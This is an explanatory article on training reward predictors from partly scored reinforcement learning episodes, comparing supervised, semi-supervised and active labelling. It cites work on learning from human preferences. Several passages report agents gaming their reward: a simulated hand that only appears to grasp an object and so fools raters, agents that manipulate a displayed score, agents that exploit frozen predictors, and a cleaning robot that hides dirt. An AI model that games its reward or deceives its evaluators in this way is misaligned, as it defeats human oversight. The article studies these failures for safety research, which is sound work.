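# Learning reward predictors from partly labelled episodes: supervised, semi-supervised and active methods compared

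## Training when only some episodes have been scored

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Most textbook methods assume that a reward follows every action. In practice, rewards are often missing because a person has to judge what the agent did, and an agent can act far faster than people can judge. This leaves a large record of behaviour of which only a small part is scored. One way to use the rest is to train a second model, a reward predictor, on the scored part and have it estimate the missing rewards.

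### Steps, episodes and payoffs

Suppose a robot arm has to tidy a table. At each step, its control program receives a description of the situation, called the state (here a camera image and the joint positions), and selects an action, such as closing the gripper or moving it two centimetres to the left. The table changes, and the next step begins. OpenAI's introductory guide *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* defines the reward as a number for how good or bad the current state of the world is. Here, raters might give one point for each cup that reaches the rack and subtract five for a broken glass. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training means adjusting that network so that rewards go up.

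An episode is one complete run at the task, from the messy table to the moment when the arm stops or its time runs out. Not every task divides up like this: *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) contrasts episodic tasks, which end when the system enters a terminal state, with continual tasks, in which the interaction could go on forever. The payoff of an episode is its total reward. If an episode has T steps with rewards r₁ to r_T, then

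payoff = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

so a run in which the arm racks six cups and breaks one glass has a payoff of 6 − 5 = 1. (Most of the literature says "return" for this sum, and often multiplies later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1 so that they count for less.)

If the arm runs 1,000 episodes and the raters have time to score 100 of them, those 100 are the labelled episodes, the other 900 are unlabelled, and the label budget is 100. The camera recorded every movement and where each cup ended up in all 1,000 episodes, so the unlabelled ones are missing only their scores.

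### The problem as researchers posed it in 2016

Paul Christiano described this situation in an informal essay of May 2016, *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. Training proceeds as in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the agent receives its reward in only some episodes. The aim is still a policy that does well in all of them. A month later Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), including Christiano, put the same problem on a research agenda for preventing AI accidents, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In a footnote, they credit his essay for much of the discussion. In their version, the agent sees its reward on a small fraction of the steps or episodes but is still judged on its performance in every episode.

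The last condition matters in practice if the training program enters 0 for every unscored step, because a missing score is not a score of zero. If chance alone decides which steps the raters see, the harm is limited to shrinking all expected rewards by the same factor and adding noise. But if the raters can see only the left half of the table, a glass that breaks on the right carries no penalty, and training will favour careless movements there.

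*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal model that separates the reward an action earns from the reward the agent observes. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task: a set of states, a set of actions, and rules for how actions change the state and what reward they earn. The monitored version adds a separate process, the monitor, which at each step either shows the agent the true reward or replaces it with a symbol for "unobserved". The agent must still maximise the sum of the true rewards, plus any rewards or penalties from the monitor itself. In the paper's example, a human supervisor leaves the room and the agent stops receiving rewards. The task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

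This model also covers rewards that can never be observed, for example because nobody supervises in the evening. No amount of experience will then reveal whether the action behind such a reward is the best or the worst available. For these cases, Kazemipour and colleagues use a cautious standard, the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward were as low as possible. Random scoring mostly avoids this problem because any situation that comes up often enough will eventually appear in a scored episode, although with 100 labels many situations may be too rare for that.

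### Random labels and requested labels

The 100 scored episodes can be chosen at random or by the learning algorithm. Under random labelling, the raters' sample resembles the whole. Under active labelling, the algorithm requests scores for the steps or episodes where it predicts they will be most useful. Amodei and colleagues found the active setting more interesting, and wanted algorithms to minimise both feedback requests and total training time (Christiano's essay stated how much one was worth in terms of the other). They also allowed for mixtures of random and active labelling.

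In Kumar's (2016) profile, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, Christiano explained his preference for requests by arguing that people do not need to evaluate every decision if they evaluate those where feedback would most reduce uncertainty. He imagined a phone that pings its owner about a calendar event during a call. The phone has never done anything similar, so the case goes to an evaluator, who asks the owner how he felt about the ping. The answer then guides the phone's behaviour in later calls.

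*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies a stricter version of the idea. At every step the agent chooses an action and also whether to see the resulting reward, which incurs a fixed penalty. Rewards it does not see still count towards its total. Krueger and colleagues point out that some rewards are not worth seeing, however small the penalty. Every game of chess passes through the starting position exactly once, whatever the policy, so knowing the reward for that position cannot change any decision. The table task also has such steps, such as the first image before the arm has moved, and raters who score randomly chosen steps will spend part of their time on them.

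Krueger and colleagues also assume that the reward arrives immediately and that the agent can ask only about what it is doing right now. Neither limit applies to raters who work from recordings. They can watch all 1,000 episodes in any order, long after the arm has stopped, so there are many more options for what to label than in Krueger and colleagues' setting.

### What happens if the unlabelled episodes go to waste

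Amodei and colleagues define a baseline that ignores the unlabelled episodes and applies an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to the labelled ones. They expected it to learn very slowly, and a short calculation for the robot arm shows why.

Suppose training runs in ten rounds of 100 episodes, and after each round the algorithm makes the actions from better-than-average episodes more likely. Each update uses 100 payoffs if every episode is scored, but only about 10 if one episode in ten is scored at random. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so the error is √10, or roughly 3.2, times as large with partial scoring, and an unlucky streak can easily make the policy worse. To have 100 scored episodes per round, the arm would have to run 1,000 per round, or 10,000 in all. It would learn nothing from 9,000 of them, and the raters would have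 to score the other 1,000, ten times their budget.

The raters also can't do all their scoring at once, as Christiano points out in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on Arbital. People can label a collection of photographs once and use it to train any number of image classifiers. But feedback on behaviour is tied to the particular system that produced it, and that system's behaviour changes as it learns. An arm that has stopped dropping cups will start to fail in ways that no early episode contains, so some of the budget has to be left for later rounds.

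The other end of the scale is the result the arm would reach if raters scored every episode. Amodei and colleagues hoped that an agent could learn almost as quickly and robustly with only some episodes scored. They proposed starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible in a random 10% of episodes, and they thought success there quite likely. Atari games would come next, where an agent might learn most of the scoring system by requesting the reward for a few well-chosen frames, such as those in which enemy ships blow up. The last test would be a task with a much more complex reward, perhaps robot locomotion with a person supplying the scores.

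Training on the labelled episodes alone is a stronger baseline than it might seem. *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar problem in language models learning to solve mathematics questions, where each attempt at a question is an episode and the label is the correct answer. Adding 3,000 unlabelled questions to 1,000 labelled ones, with the model's own confidence as the reward for the unlabelled questions, raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points over training on the labelled questions alone. A more selective method, which used an unlabelled question only if the model's progress on it resembled its progress on the labelled ones, raised accuracy by 3.2 points over the same baseline. The robot arm differs in one respect, because a rater's score for one tidied table covers only that episode, whereas a correct answer can be used to score every attempt at its question.

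### Three ways to do better

"Semi-supervised" has several meanings in this literature. Christiano and Amodei et al. use "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" for the whole problem of partly visible rewards. "Semi-supervised reward learning" is narrower and refers to one way to train the predictor. In *Semi-Supervised Offline Reinforcement Learning with Action-Free Trajectories* (2023), the unlabelled records include all the rewards but lack the agent's actions.

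**Supervised reward learning** adds a predictor to the baseline. The predictor trains only on the 100 labelled episodes, then estimates the payoffs of the remaining 900 so that the policy can learn from all 1,000. Amodei and colleagues left open whether it should predict the reward of each step or of a whole episode, but they wanted estimated payoffs to carry less weight than known ones or to come with a measure of uncertainty. They considered the approach feasible because many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a very similar predictor, which forecasts future reward for comparison with the actual outcome.

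**Semi-supervised reward learning** uses the 900 unlabelled episodes to train the predictor itself. These recordings show what tables look like at the end of a run, and which differences between them are common and which are rare. A predictor that can already distinguish stacked cups from scattered ones needs fewer scores to learn which of the two the raters like. A model or a rule can also supply provisional scores, known as pseudo-labels, which are then used for training as if they were true. Yang and colleagues describe how this can go wrong when the pseudo-label is the model's most frequent answer. If that answer is false, training on it makes the model give it even more often.

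**Active reward learning** changes which episodes get scored. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), another study of language models, makes the same distinction between active and semi-supervised methods. Semi-supervised methods typically take the labelled set as given and try to get more out of the existing data, while active methods decide which items people should label. The two are easy to combine, and the method in that study does so, using true labels for the items it selects and pseudo-labels for others.

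Let L be the set of labelled episodes, U the set of unlabelled episodes, and f the reward predictor.

- Supervised: choose f to minimise error(f, L).
- Semi-supervised: choose f to minimise error(f, L) + λ · penalty(f, U), where the penalty is some measure of poor fit that needs no true scores and λ sets how much it counts.
- Active: choose L as well, with at most 100 members, and then fit f in either of the ways above.

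Unlabelled episodes can also improve an agent's value estimates (its forecasts of future reward from a given state) or its model of how the environment responds to actions. Neither use requires a reward predictor.

### Why the number of evaluations matters

Amodei and colleagues were concerned with accidents as well as the cost of labelling. They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong, and one category covers designers who know the right objective, or could consult a person about it, but find it too expensive to do so often. The system then has to extrapolate from a few samples and may do so badly. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), the company's announcement of the paper, described the research question as whether agents can efficiently achieve goals "for which feedback is very expensive".

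"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose goal is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Nobody can provide that assessment for every training run. The usual substitute is an easily measured sign such as the absence of visible dirt, which a robot can achieve by pushing the dirt under a rug. If inspecting the result of one episode takes three hours, inspecting all 1,000 episodes takes 3,000 hours, well over a year of full-time work for one person. Inspecting 100 takes 300 hours, which a small team could manage in two weeks. A method that learns nearly as well from 100 careful inspections as from 1,000 therefore lets the designers use careful inspection, rather than a dirt sensor, as the final measure of success.

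An agent with a few detailed evaluations can learn which simpler signs predict them. It might first learn that asking "is the room clean?" is a good predictor, later that visible dirt is easier to check but less accurate, and when to trust each. Amodei and colleagues suggested that such an agent would have a reason not to hide a mess, since doing so breaks the link between visible dirt and the real evaluation. That argument depends on the detailed evaluations being reliable and on the agent having enough of them to learn where the link fails.

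Amodei gave an everyday example in a podcast interview (Conn, *Transcript*, 2016). A cleaning robot that asks every possible owner about every object it finds will never throw away the wrong thing, but no one would buy it. He wanted a robot that asks the first couple of times and then predicts the answer, even though it might discard something its owner wanted to keep.

When fewer episodes are evaluated, more effort can go into each one, but the evaluator may still lack the competence to judge them. Christiano told Kumar that an amateur can come to understand a stronger chess player's move by spending hours on it. He also expected that people would be unable to judge some machines' decisions reliably on their own, and proposed that other AI systems help evaluate them. A rater can tell whether a table is tidy, so the only difficulty with the robot arm is the cost of evaluation.

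## Collecting labels and fitting the reward predictor

For the robot arm, supervised reward learning works like this:

1. Choose what the raters will judge: steps, whole episodes or short clips.
2. Collect the labels and put some of them aside for testing.
3. Fit the reward predictor to the other labels. A training program adjusts the predictor to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs match the labels.
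4. Check the predictor against the labels put aside.
5. Run it on the unlabelled episodes, and train the policy on the estimated rewards together with the known ones.
6. Let the new policy run, label some of what it does, and fit the predictor again.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the comparison-based version as a repeating cycle: the current policy produces behaviour, a rater compares pairs of clips, the predictor learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the predicted reward. The policy acts at random in the first cycle, so the first labels are for an untrained agent's behaviour.

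### What raters can judge

Suppose each run of the arm lasts two minutes and the camera takes ten pictures a second. An episode then has 1,200 steps.

Scoring every step gives the most detail, because it records that the picture in which the glass breaks is worth −5 and the pictures around it are worth 0. But at three seconds per judgement, a rater needs an hour per episode, or 100 hours for 100 episodes. Giving the whole episode a single score takes only as long as watching the video, so 100 episodes take a little over three hours. The total is correct, but it doesn't show which steps it came from.

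*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a faster way to label steps. The rater moves a cursor through the video and draws a curve whose height, from 0 to 1, shows how close the robot is to finishing its task. A green band at the top marks the frames in which the robot has reached the goal. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way. The method works well when people can easily tell which of two moments is closer to the goal, as in most tasks where a robot handles objects. Cabi and colleagues expected it to work badly where speed matters or where movements repeat, as in walking.

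The height of the curve at a given step represents progress so far, not points earned at that step. An agent trained to maximise the sum of these heights therefore gets a higher total if it finishes early and keeps the result in place. Designers often want this, but it differs from a reward of one point per cup.

The fourth option is to have raters compare two clips, short stretches cut from one or two episodes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), raters watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the one in which better things happened. They could also declare a tie or answer "can't tell", and the system discarded the pairs they couldn't judge. Comparisons took three to five seconds on average. The researchers chose this method mainly because people answered "which is better?" more consistently than "how good is this?".

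A comparison reveals little about the size of a reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, point out that a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100. The predictor can only learn the difference if it is also trained on pairs that involve rewards in between. In the submarine game Seaquest, the comparisons did not convey how much more the player earns for surfacing with a full load of divers than for shooting enemies. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses this by letting the rater record how much better the preferred clip is, as any value between 0 and 1. The extra detail is only useful if raters use the scale in the same way, which they may not.

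Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. With longer ones, rating time grew in proportion to clip length, and the researchers used the shortest clips for which it did. Earlier studies had asked raters to compare whole episodes. By using clips, Christiano and colleagues gathered about 100 times as many comparisons as those studies for less than ten times as much human time.

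Some researchers compare single moments instead of clips. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that these comparisons can be easy to collect, since the rater looks at one frame of a video game instead of a video, and that they give a richer training signal. In the 2017 robot tasks, however, single frames needed many more comparisons than clips to reach the same result. The better choice probably depends on how much a still picture shows. For example, a still picture can show whether a cup is in the rack, but not whether the arm is about to drop it.

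The table shows how much a rater could label in 200 minutes, assuming three seconds per step, 300 sketched frames a minute and 750 comparisons an hour. Ibarz and colleagues used the last of these rates in their estimates.

| What the rater judges | Labels in 200 minutes | What the label reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | about 3 episodes | size and timing of each reward | what happens in all the other episodes |
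| Whole episode | 100 episodes | total reward | which steps earned it |
| Curve over the video | 50 episodes | when progress rises and falls | a common scale for different raters |
| Two clips | 2,500 pairs | which clip is better | by how much, and because of which step |

A budget of "100 labels" is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one label. Making 100 comparisons takes eight minutes, while scoring 100 episodes step by step takes two and a half working weeks.

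### Fitting numerical scores

If raters give a number for each step, the usual loss is the squared error. For a step with state s and score r, it is

loss = (f(s) − r)²,

and the training program averages this over all labelled steps. If the predictor gives −1 for a broken glass that the rater scored −5, the loss for that step is 16. Large mistakes count for much more than small ones. When raters disagree, the squared error is lowest at their average: if half of them give −5 for a broken glass and the other half −3, the best single prediction is −4.

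Some labels have only two values, such as "tidy" and "not tidy". Here the predictor's output passes through a function that turns any number into a probability p between 0 and 1, and the loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −log p if the label is "tidy", and −log(1 − p) if it is "not tidy".

If a predictor gives a table a 0.9 probability of being tidy, its loss is 0.11 when the table is tidy and 2.30 when it is untidy. Confident mistakes therefore increase the loss sharply. Over many similar tables, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability p equals the share that raters called tidy.

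### One score for 1,200 steps

A score for a whole episode can also train a predictor of single steps. The predictor gives an output for each step, the program adds the outputs up, and the loss compares their sum with the payoff R that the rater gave:

loss = (f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(s_T) − R)².

This lets the policy learn from a reward at every step even though raters scored only totals. But the loss depends only on the sum of the predicted rewards. If that sum is too low by 3, the loss pushes the prediction for every step up equally, including steps in which nothing happened.

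In the run where the arm racks six cups and breaks one glass, the payoff is 1. Let c be the value the predictor gives to racking a cup and g the value it gives to breaking a glass, with 0 for everything else. The predictor fits this label if 6c + g = 1. The correct values, c = 1 and g = −5, satisfy this equation, but so do c = 0.5 and g = −2, and even c = 0 and g = 1, which would make breaking glasses the only way to earn points. A second episode with four cups racked, no broken glass and a payoff of 4 gives 4c = 4, so c must be 1 and g must be −5.

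More episodes don't always help. The gripper opens each time the arm puts a cup in the rack. If every labelled episode contains one opening for each racked cup, the labels only show that an opening and a racked cup are worth 1 point together. A predictor could assign the whole point to the opening and still get every payoff right. With 100 labelled episodes of 1,200 steps each, only 100 totals restrict 120,000 step outputs. The predictor's structure narrows the choice further, since a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar pictures.

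Crediting the wrong event does no harm as long as the events keep occurring together, because the totals remain correct. They become wrong once a policy produces the credited event without the other. For example, a robot arm trained on this predictor can collect a point each time it opens its gripper in mid-air.

Shorter units reduce the ambiguity but don't remove it. Christiano and colleagues tested a version of the summed loss on clips. A program supplied each clip's true total reward, and the predictor was trained to make its step outputs add up to that total. On the simulated robot tasks, this worked much worse than training on comparisons. They thought the rewards varied too much in size for the predictor to match exact totals, and that comparisons lessened this problem. On Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

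### Fitting comparisons and curves

A comparison contains no number to match. The standard approach, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, assumes that each clip has a hidden total value and that raters usually, but not always, choose the clip with the higher one. If A and B are the sums of the predictor's step outputs over the two clips, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first clip is

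P = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(B − A)).

Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the probability that one beats the other. The loss is the cross-entropy between P and the rater's choice. If the predictor gives the first clip a total of 3 and the second a total of 1, P is 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the rater prefers the first clip and 2.13 if the rater prefers the second. A tie counts as half of each, which gives a loss of 1.13. The loss for a tie is lowest when the two totals are equal.

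Only the difference between A and B appears in the formula. If the predictor adds 10 to every step of two equally long clips, both gain the same amount and P does not change, so the comparisons can't fix the zero point of the reward. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero and rescaled them to a constant spread before they trained the policy. For the robot arm, a predictor trained on comparisons therefore gives estimates in its own units. Combining these estimates with raters' points requires working out how the two scales relate, which takes at least a few episodes with ordinary scores.

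The formula also assumes that mistakes become vanishingly rare when one clip is much better, but raters sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. The 2017 system allowed for this by modelling raters as choosing at random 10% of the time, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. No choice then has a predicted probability below 5%, so a single slip can't produce an enormous loss.

Cabi and colleagues decided against the obvious loss for curves, squared error at each frame, after seeing what their raters drew. Raters agreed closely on which moments of an episode were better than others, but often differed in the overall scale of their curves. If two people drew the same shape, but one curve rose to 0.6 by the middle of the task and the other only to 0.4, squared error would count this difference as a disagreement about how well the robot was doing.

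They used the curves to compare frames within the same episode instead. If the rater placed one frame more than 0.2 above another, the predictor had to place it at least 0.1 higher as well:

loss = max(0, f(worse frame) − f(better frame) + 0.1).

If the predictor gives the better frame 0.55 and the worse one 0.50, the order is right but the gap is too small, and the loss is 0.05. The loss is zero once the gap reaches 0.1. A second term for success, with ten times the weight, required scores of at least 0.9 for frames above 0.85 on the rater's curve and at most 0.7 for frames below 0.85. This term gives the predictor a fixed reference point that comparisons alone lack, because "finished" means the same to every rater.

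### Testing on labels that the predictor has not seen

A neural network can memorise 100 labels without learning anything about tidiness. The labels put aside for testing show whether it has, because a predictor that has only memorised its training data will do badly on them. For the robot arm, the test data should be whole episodes, because two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the predictor can do well on the test by memory alone.

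Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the comparisons for each predictor and used them to adjust a penalty on large network weights during training. The adjustments kept the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training comparisons. A larger ratio would have suggested that the predictor was memorising the training comparisons, and a smaller one that the penalty was preventing it from learning as much as it could.

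Once the predictor passes, scoring more recordings takes only computing time. Cabi and colleagues stored more than 400 hours of robot experience, including demonstrations by human operators, random movements and attempts at other tasks. For each new task, raters sketched curves for a limited set of episodes. The predictor then scored every stored recording, and the researchers trained a policy on the scored recordings without running the robot. To make sure the policy saw enough of the new task, they drew a quarter of each training batch from episodes recorded for it.

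Held-out labels come from the same policies as the training labels, so they measure only how well the predictor scores behaviour that the agent has already shown.

### The 2017 human-preference system

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) established this approach for deep reinforcement learning. The policy trained on predicted rewards while raters compared new clips of its behaviour and the predictor trained on their answers. The system averaged the outputs of three predictors and sent raters the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most, although on some tasks this selection method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

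The researchers tried it on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games whose real rewards they hid from the agent. Besides human raters, they used a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With these synthetic labels, they could repeat the experiments many times and separate the effects of human error from other problems.

With 700 comparisons from people, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. Depending on the task, it took between one and two human labels to match the effect of one synthetic label. Human labels did better than synthetic ones on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, because the instructions told raters to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested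 that the predictor had given credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward, which guided the agent earlier. Ambiguity about which step deserves credit can therefore help the agent learn.

Atari games were harder. On Beamrider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved a great deal but never reached that level. With 5,500 labels from people, results were usually similar to those with synthetic labels or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on people's labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on people's labels did better than agents trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. An agent that explores at random seldom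 overtakes, so it seldom earns points from the game.

The researchers also trained behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

In all these experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. A day of computing for an Atari agent cost about $25 at the time, and 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would gain little, since the two costs were already comparable. This conclusion applies to clips that anyone can judge in four seconds, but not to labels that each require a three-hour inspection of an office.

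### How a good proxy stops being valid

Atari games show the player's score on the screen, so Amodei and colleagues proposed them as a simple test case. An agent should be able to learn a game from very few true rewards by relying on the displayed score. They also proposed a more complicated version in which the agent can change the display without changing the real score.

Suppose raters have access to the real score and label 100 episodes, and the score display is correct in all of them. A predictor that reads the displayed digits has almost no error on the training or held-out labels. A second predictor, which detects exploding enemy ships, does no better and perhaps slightly worse. The data give no reason to prefer the second predictor, and the digits are easier to learn.

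The policy then trains on the first predictor's output. If some odd sequence of moves makes the display jump by 10,000 points, reinforcement learning will make those moves more frequent once the agent comes across them, because they earn far more predicted reward than shooting ships. The predictor hasn't changed and still scores all the old episodes correctly. But the displayed score was a good proxy only for policies that left the display alone, and the agent no longer has such a policy. Training on a predictor searches for behaviour that the predictor rates highly, including behaviour it overrates.

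Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score, so their predictors had to learn from events in the game. This removed one proxy, but a similar failure occurred when they collected all the labels at the start of training and never refitted the predictor. The agents did poorly even though the number of labels was about the same. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The researchers explained that the agent visits different situations as it learns, so a predictor trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses point after point, so clips of its play contain plenty of evidence that losing points is bad but very little about winning them.

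Ibarz and colleagues studied the problem more directly a year later. They trained agents on nine Atari games using recordings of an expert player and up to 6,800 comparisons, and refitted the predictor every 100,000 steps. In one test, they froze the predictor from the most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games, the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the predictor scored too highly.

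These predictors were trained on labels from a complete training run, including labels on a successful agent's play. But a new agent takes its own route through the game and can find errors that the first agent never encountered. The quality of the fit didn't reveal this problem. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the training loss was close to the minimum possible given the share of ties. In Enduro, it was more than four times the minimum, yet the agents learned to play well because the predictor detected crashes and other important events, even though it couldn't separate clips that differed by a single point.

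Ibarz and colleagues also traced some of the exploitation to reward assigned to the wrong steps. The learned rewards matched the real ones better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that comes slightly too early or too late. The robot arm that earns points for opening its gripper shows the same weakness.

### Fresh labels from the current policy

Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation of the reward predictor when it kept learning alongside the agent. Sometimes the real score fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, but raters then marked down clips of the new behaviour, and the refitted predictor stopped rewarding it. The system chose these clips at random from the agent's latest play.

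Random choice gives common behaviour a high chance of appearing in the sample, regardless of the predictor's output. Suppose the new policy manipulates the score display in 30% of its episodes and raters check the real score in 20 episodes chosen at random. The probability that they miss the manipulation is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. If the agent manipulates the display in only 5% of episodes, the probability of missing it is 36%, and it takes 59 labels to bring this below 5%. Labels on old episodes would never reveal the manipulation. A rule that selects only episodes where the predictor is unsure would also miss it if the predictor reads the manipulated digits with complete confidence.

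Once raters have labelled a few manipulated episodes, the training data include episodes with a high displayed score but a low real one. A predictor that relies only on the displayed digits now has a large loss, and refitting makes it rely more on other evidence, such as exploding ships. The agent may then find another weakness in the predictor, so labelling and refitting have to continue for as long as the policy is changing.

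Cabi and colleagues had a similar experience with real robots. Early predictors often gave high rewards to undesired behaviour, which they called "delusions", and the policies exploited these errors. A rater then sketched new reward curves for some of the episodes where this happened, and the researchers retrained the predictor and policy. Most tasks needed two or three rounds. This approach is more targeted than random labelling, but someone has to watch the robot to notice the problem.

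All three systems collected some of their labels after training began. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons before training on the robot tasks, and 500 of the 5,500 on Atari. Ibarz and colleagues collected 500 of their 6,800 Atari comparisons before training. The rate of labelling fell during training, since the early predictor needs the most correction but later behaviour still has to be checked. The 2017 system also trained its Atari predictors on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that the many old labels would not outweigh the new ones.

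Fresh labels help only if they are correct. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences*, an announcement of the 2017 work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object, and raters rewarded it. More labels from the same camera would have made the problem worse. The researchers solved it by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

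Raters may also reward something other than the task. In the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, human raters in Pong and Breakout prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could benefit from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game itself doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were simply mistakes. These errors made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and few comparisons are informative.

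### MemReward: predicting rewards for language models

*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies supervised reward learning to language models that learn to answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Each attempt at a question consists of the model's written reasoning and its final answer. In the main experiments, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it is available to the learner for only 20% of the training questions.

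MemReward stores the labelled questions and the model's early attempts at them in a graph, where each question, piece of reasoning and answer is a separate point. Links connect questions with similar wording, questions with the reasoning they led to, and reasoning with the answer it produced. The reward predictor is a graph neural network, which starts with a list of numbers representing the text at each point and repeatedly mixes in the numbers from linked points. It learns how much weight to give each type of link. It then combines the numbers for a question and an attempt into one score, and training minimises the cross-entropy between that score and the true rewards.

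During reinforcement learning, the language model makes several attempts at each question, and training makes attempts that receive more than the group's average reward more likely. Attempts at labelled questions receive their true reward. For an unlabelled question, the system links the new attempts to the graph through the most similar labelled questions, and the predictor estimates the probability that each attempt is correct. Attempts with a probability above 0.5 get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The predictor trains only on labelled attempts, so this is supervised reward learning, although Luo and colleagues present it as an alternative to semi-supervised methods.

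The MemReward paper compares its method with training on the labelled 20% alone and with training on true rewards for every question. It reports that MemReward reached 97.3% of the fully labelled result on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, and 96.6% on the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Training on the labelled 20% alone already reached 95.6% and 89.0%, so MemReward added only 1.7 and 7.6 percentage points. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between partial and full labelling MemReward closed, which is a stricter measure.

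| Model or test | Labelled 20% only | MemReward | All labelled | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ten benchmarks | 62.72 | 68.10 | 70.47 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ten benchmarks | 75.67 | 77.02 | 79.12 | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ten benchmarks | 67.41 | 70.05 | 72.91 | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ten benchmarks | 74.62 | 77.62 | 79.39 | 63% |
| TruthfulQA, judged by a language model | 36.73 | 39.59 | 44.90 | 35% |
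| Chatbot Arena, human preferences | 57.33 | 59.00 | 63.00 | 29% |
| HotpotQA, graded by overlap with the right answer | 39.42 | 42.10 | 47.17 | 35% |

MemReward helped in every row, but it helped least where people supplied the labels. The gains also varied by subject. On the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with using the labelled 20% alone, MemReward raised the score on a set of difficult mathematics problems by 6.4 points but slightly lowered the scores on both programming tests.

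Unlike the Atari systems, MemReward never refits its predictor during reinforcement learning. The predictor judged 83.8% of attempts correctly on a test set, but only 74.9% to 77.3% over the 410 updates used to train the 3-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy didn't fall steadily during training, as that of the frozen Atari predictors did. The true rewards on a fifth of the questions may have helped to keep the policy from exploiting the predictor's errors, and 410 updates may be too few for a language model to learn to exploit them. Exploitation can also occur without a fall in overall accuracy if the errors shift towards wrong answers that look convincing.

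A test with deliberate errors makes the source of the gains less certain. On the 1.5-billion model, Luo and colleagues reversed each predicted reward with a fixed probability and left the true rewards alone. The average score fell by 0.72 points at 30% and by 1.01 at 50%. Reversing half the predictions at random leaves them with no information about the answers. If the test started from the 68.10 in the table, the model still scored about 67.1 at that level, more than 4 points above training on the labelled questions alone. Most of the gain on this model would then come from something other than accurate predictions, perhaps from training on more questions. The score fell much further only when most predictions were wrong, by 10 points at 70% and 21 points at 90%.

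On the 3-billion model, the quality of the predicted rewards seems to matter more. A method that used the model's own most confident answers as pseudo-labels scored 72.55, about 3 points below training on the labelled questions alone. Copying rewards from similar questions by a fixed rule scored 75.97, hardly better than that baseline. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the learned graph network causes the improvement. Training the larger model with coin-flip rewards would test this more directly.

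## Estimating average payoff from labelled and unlabelled episodes

The robot arm's designers need to know a new policy's average payoff before they put it into use. Training also requires this average when the algorithm reinforces better-than-average episodes. A reward predictor can score every recording, but the average of its scores includes its errors. A small random sample of true labels is enough to correct that average.

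### Three estimates of one success rate

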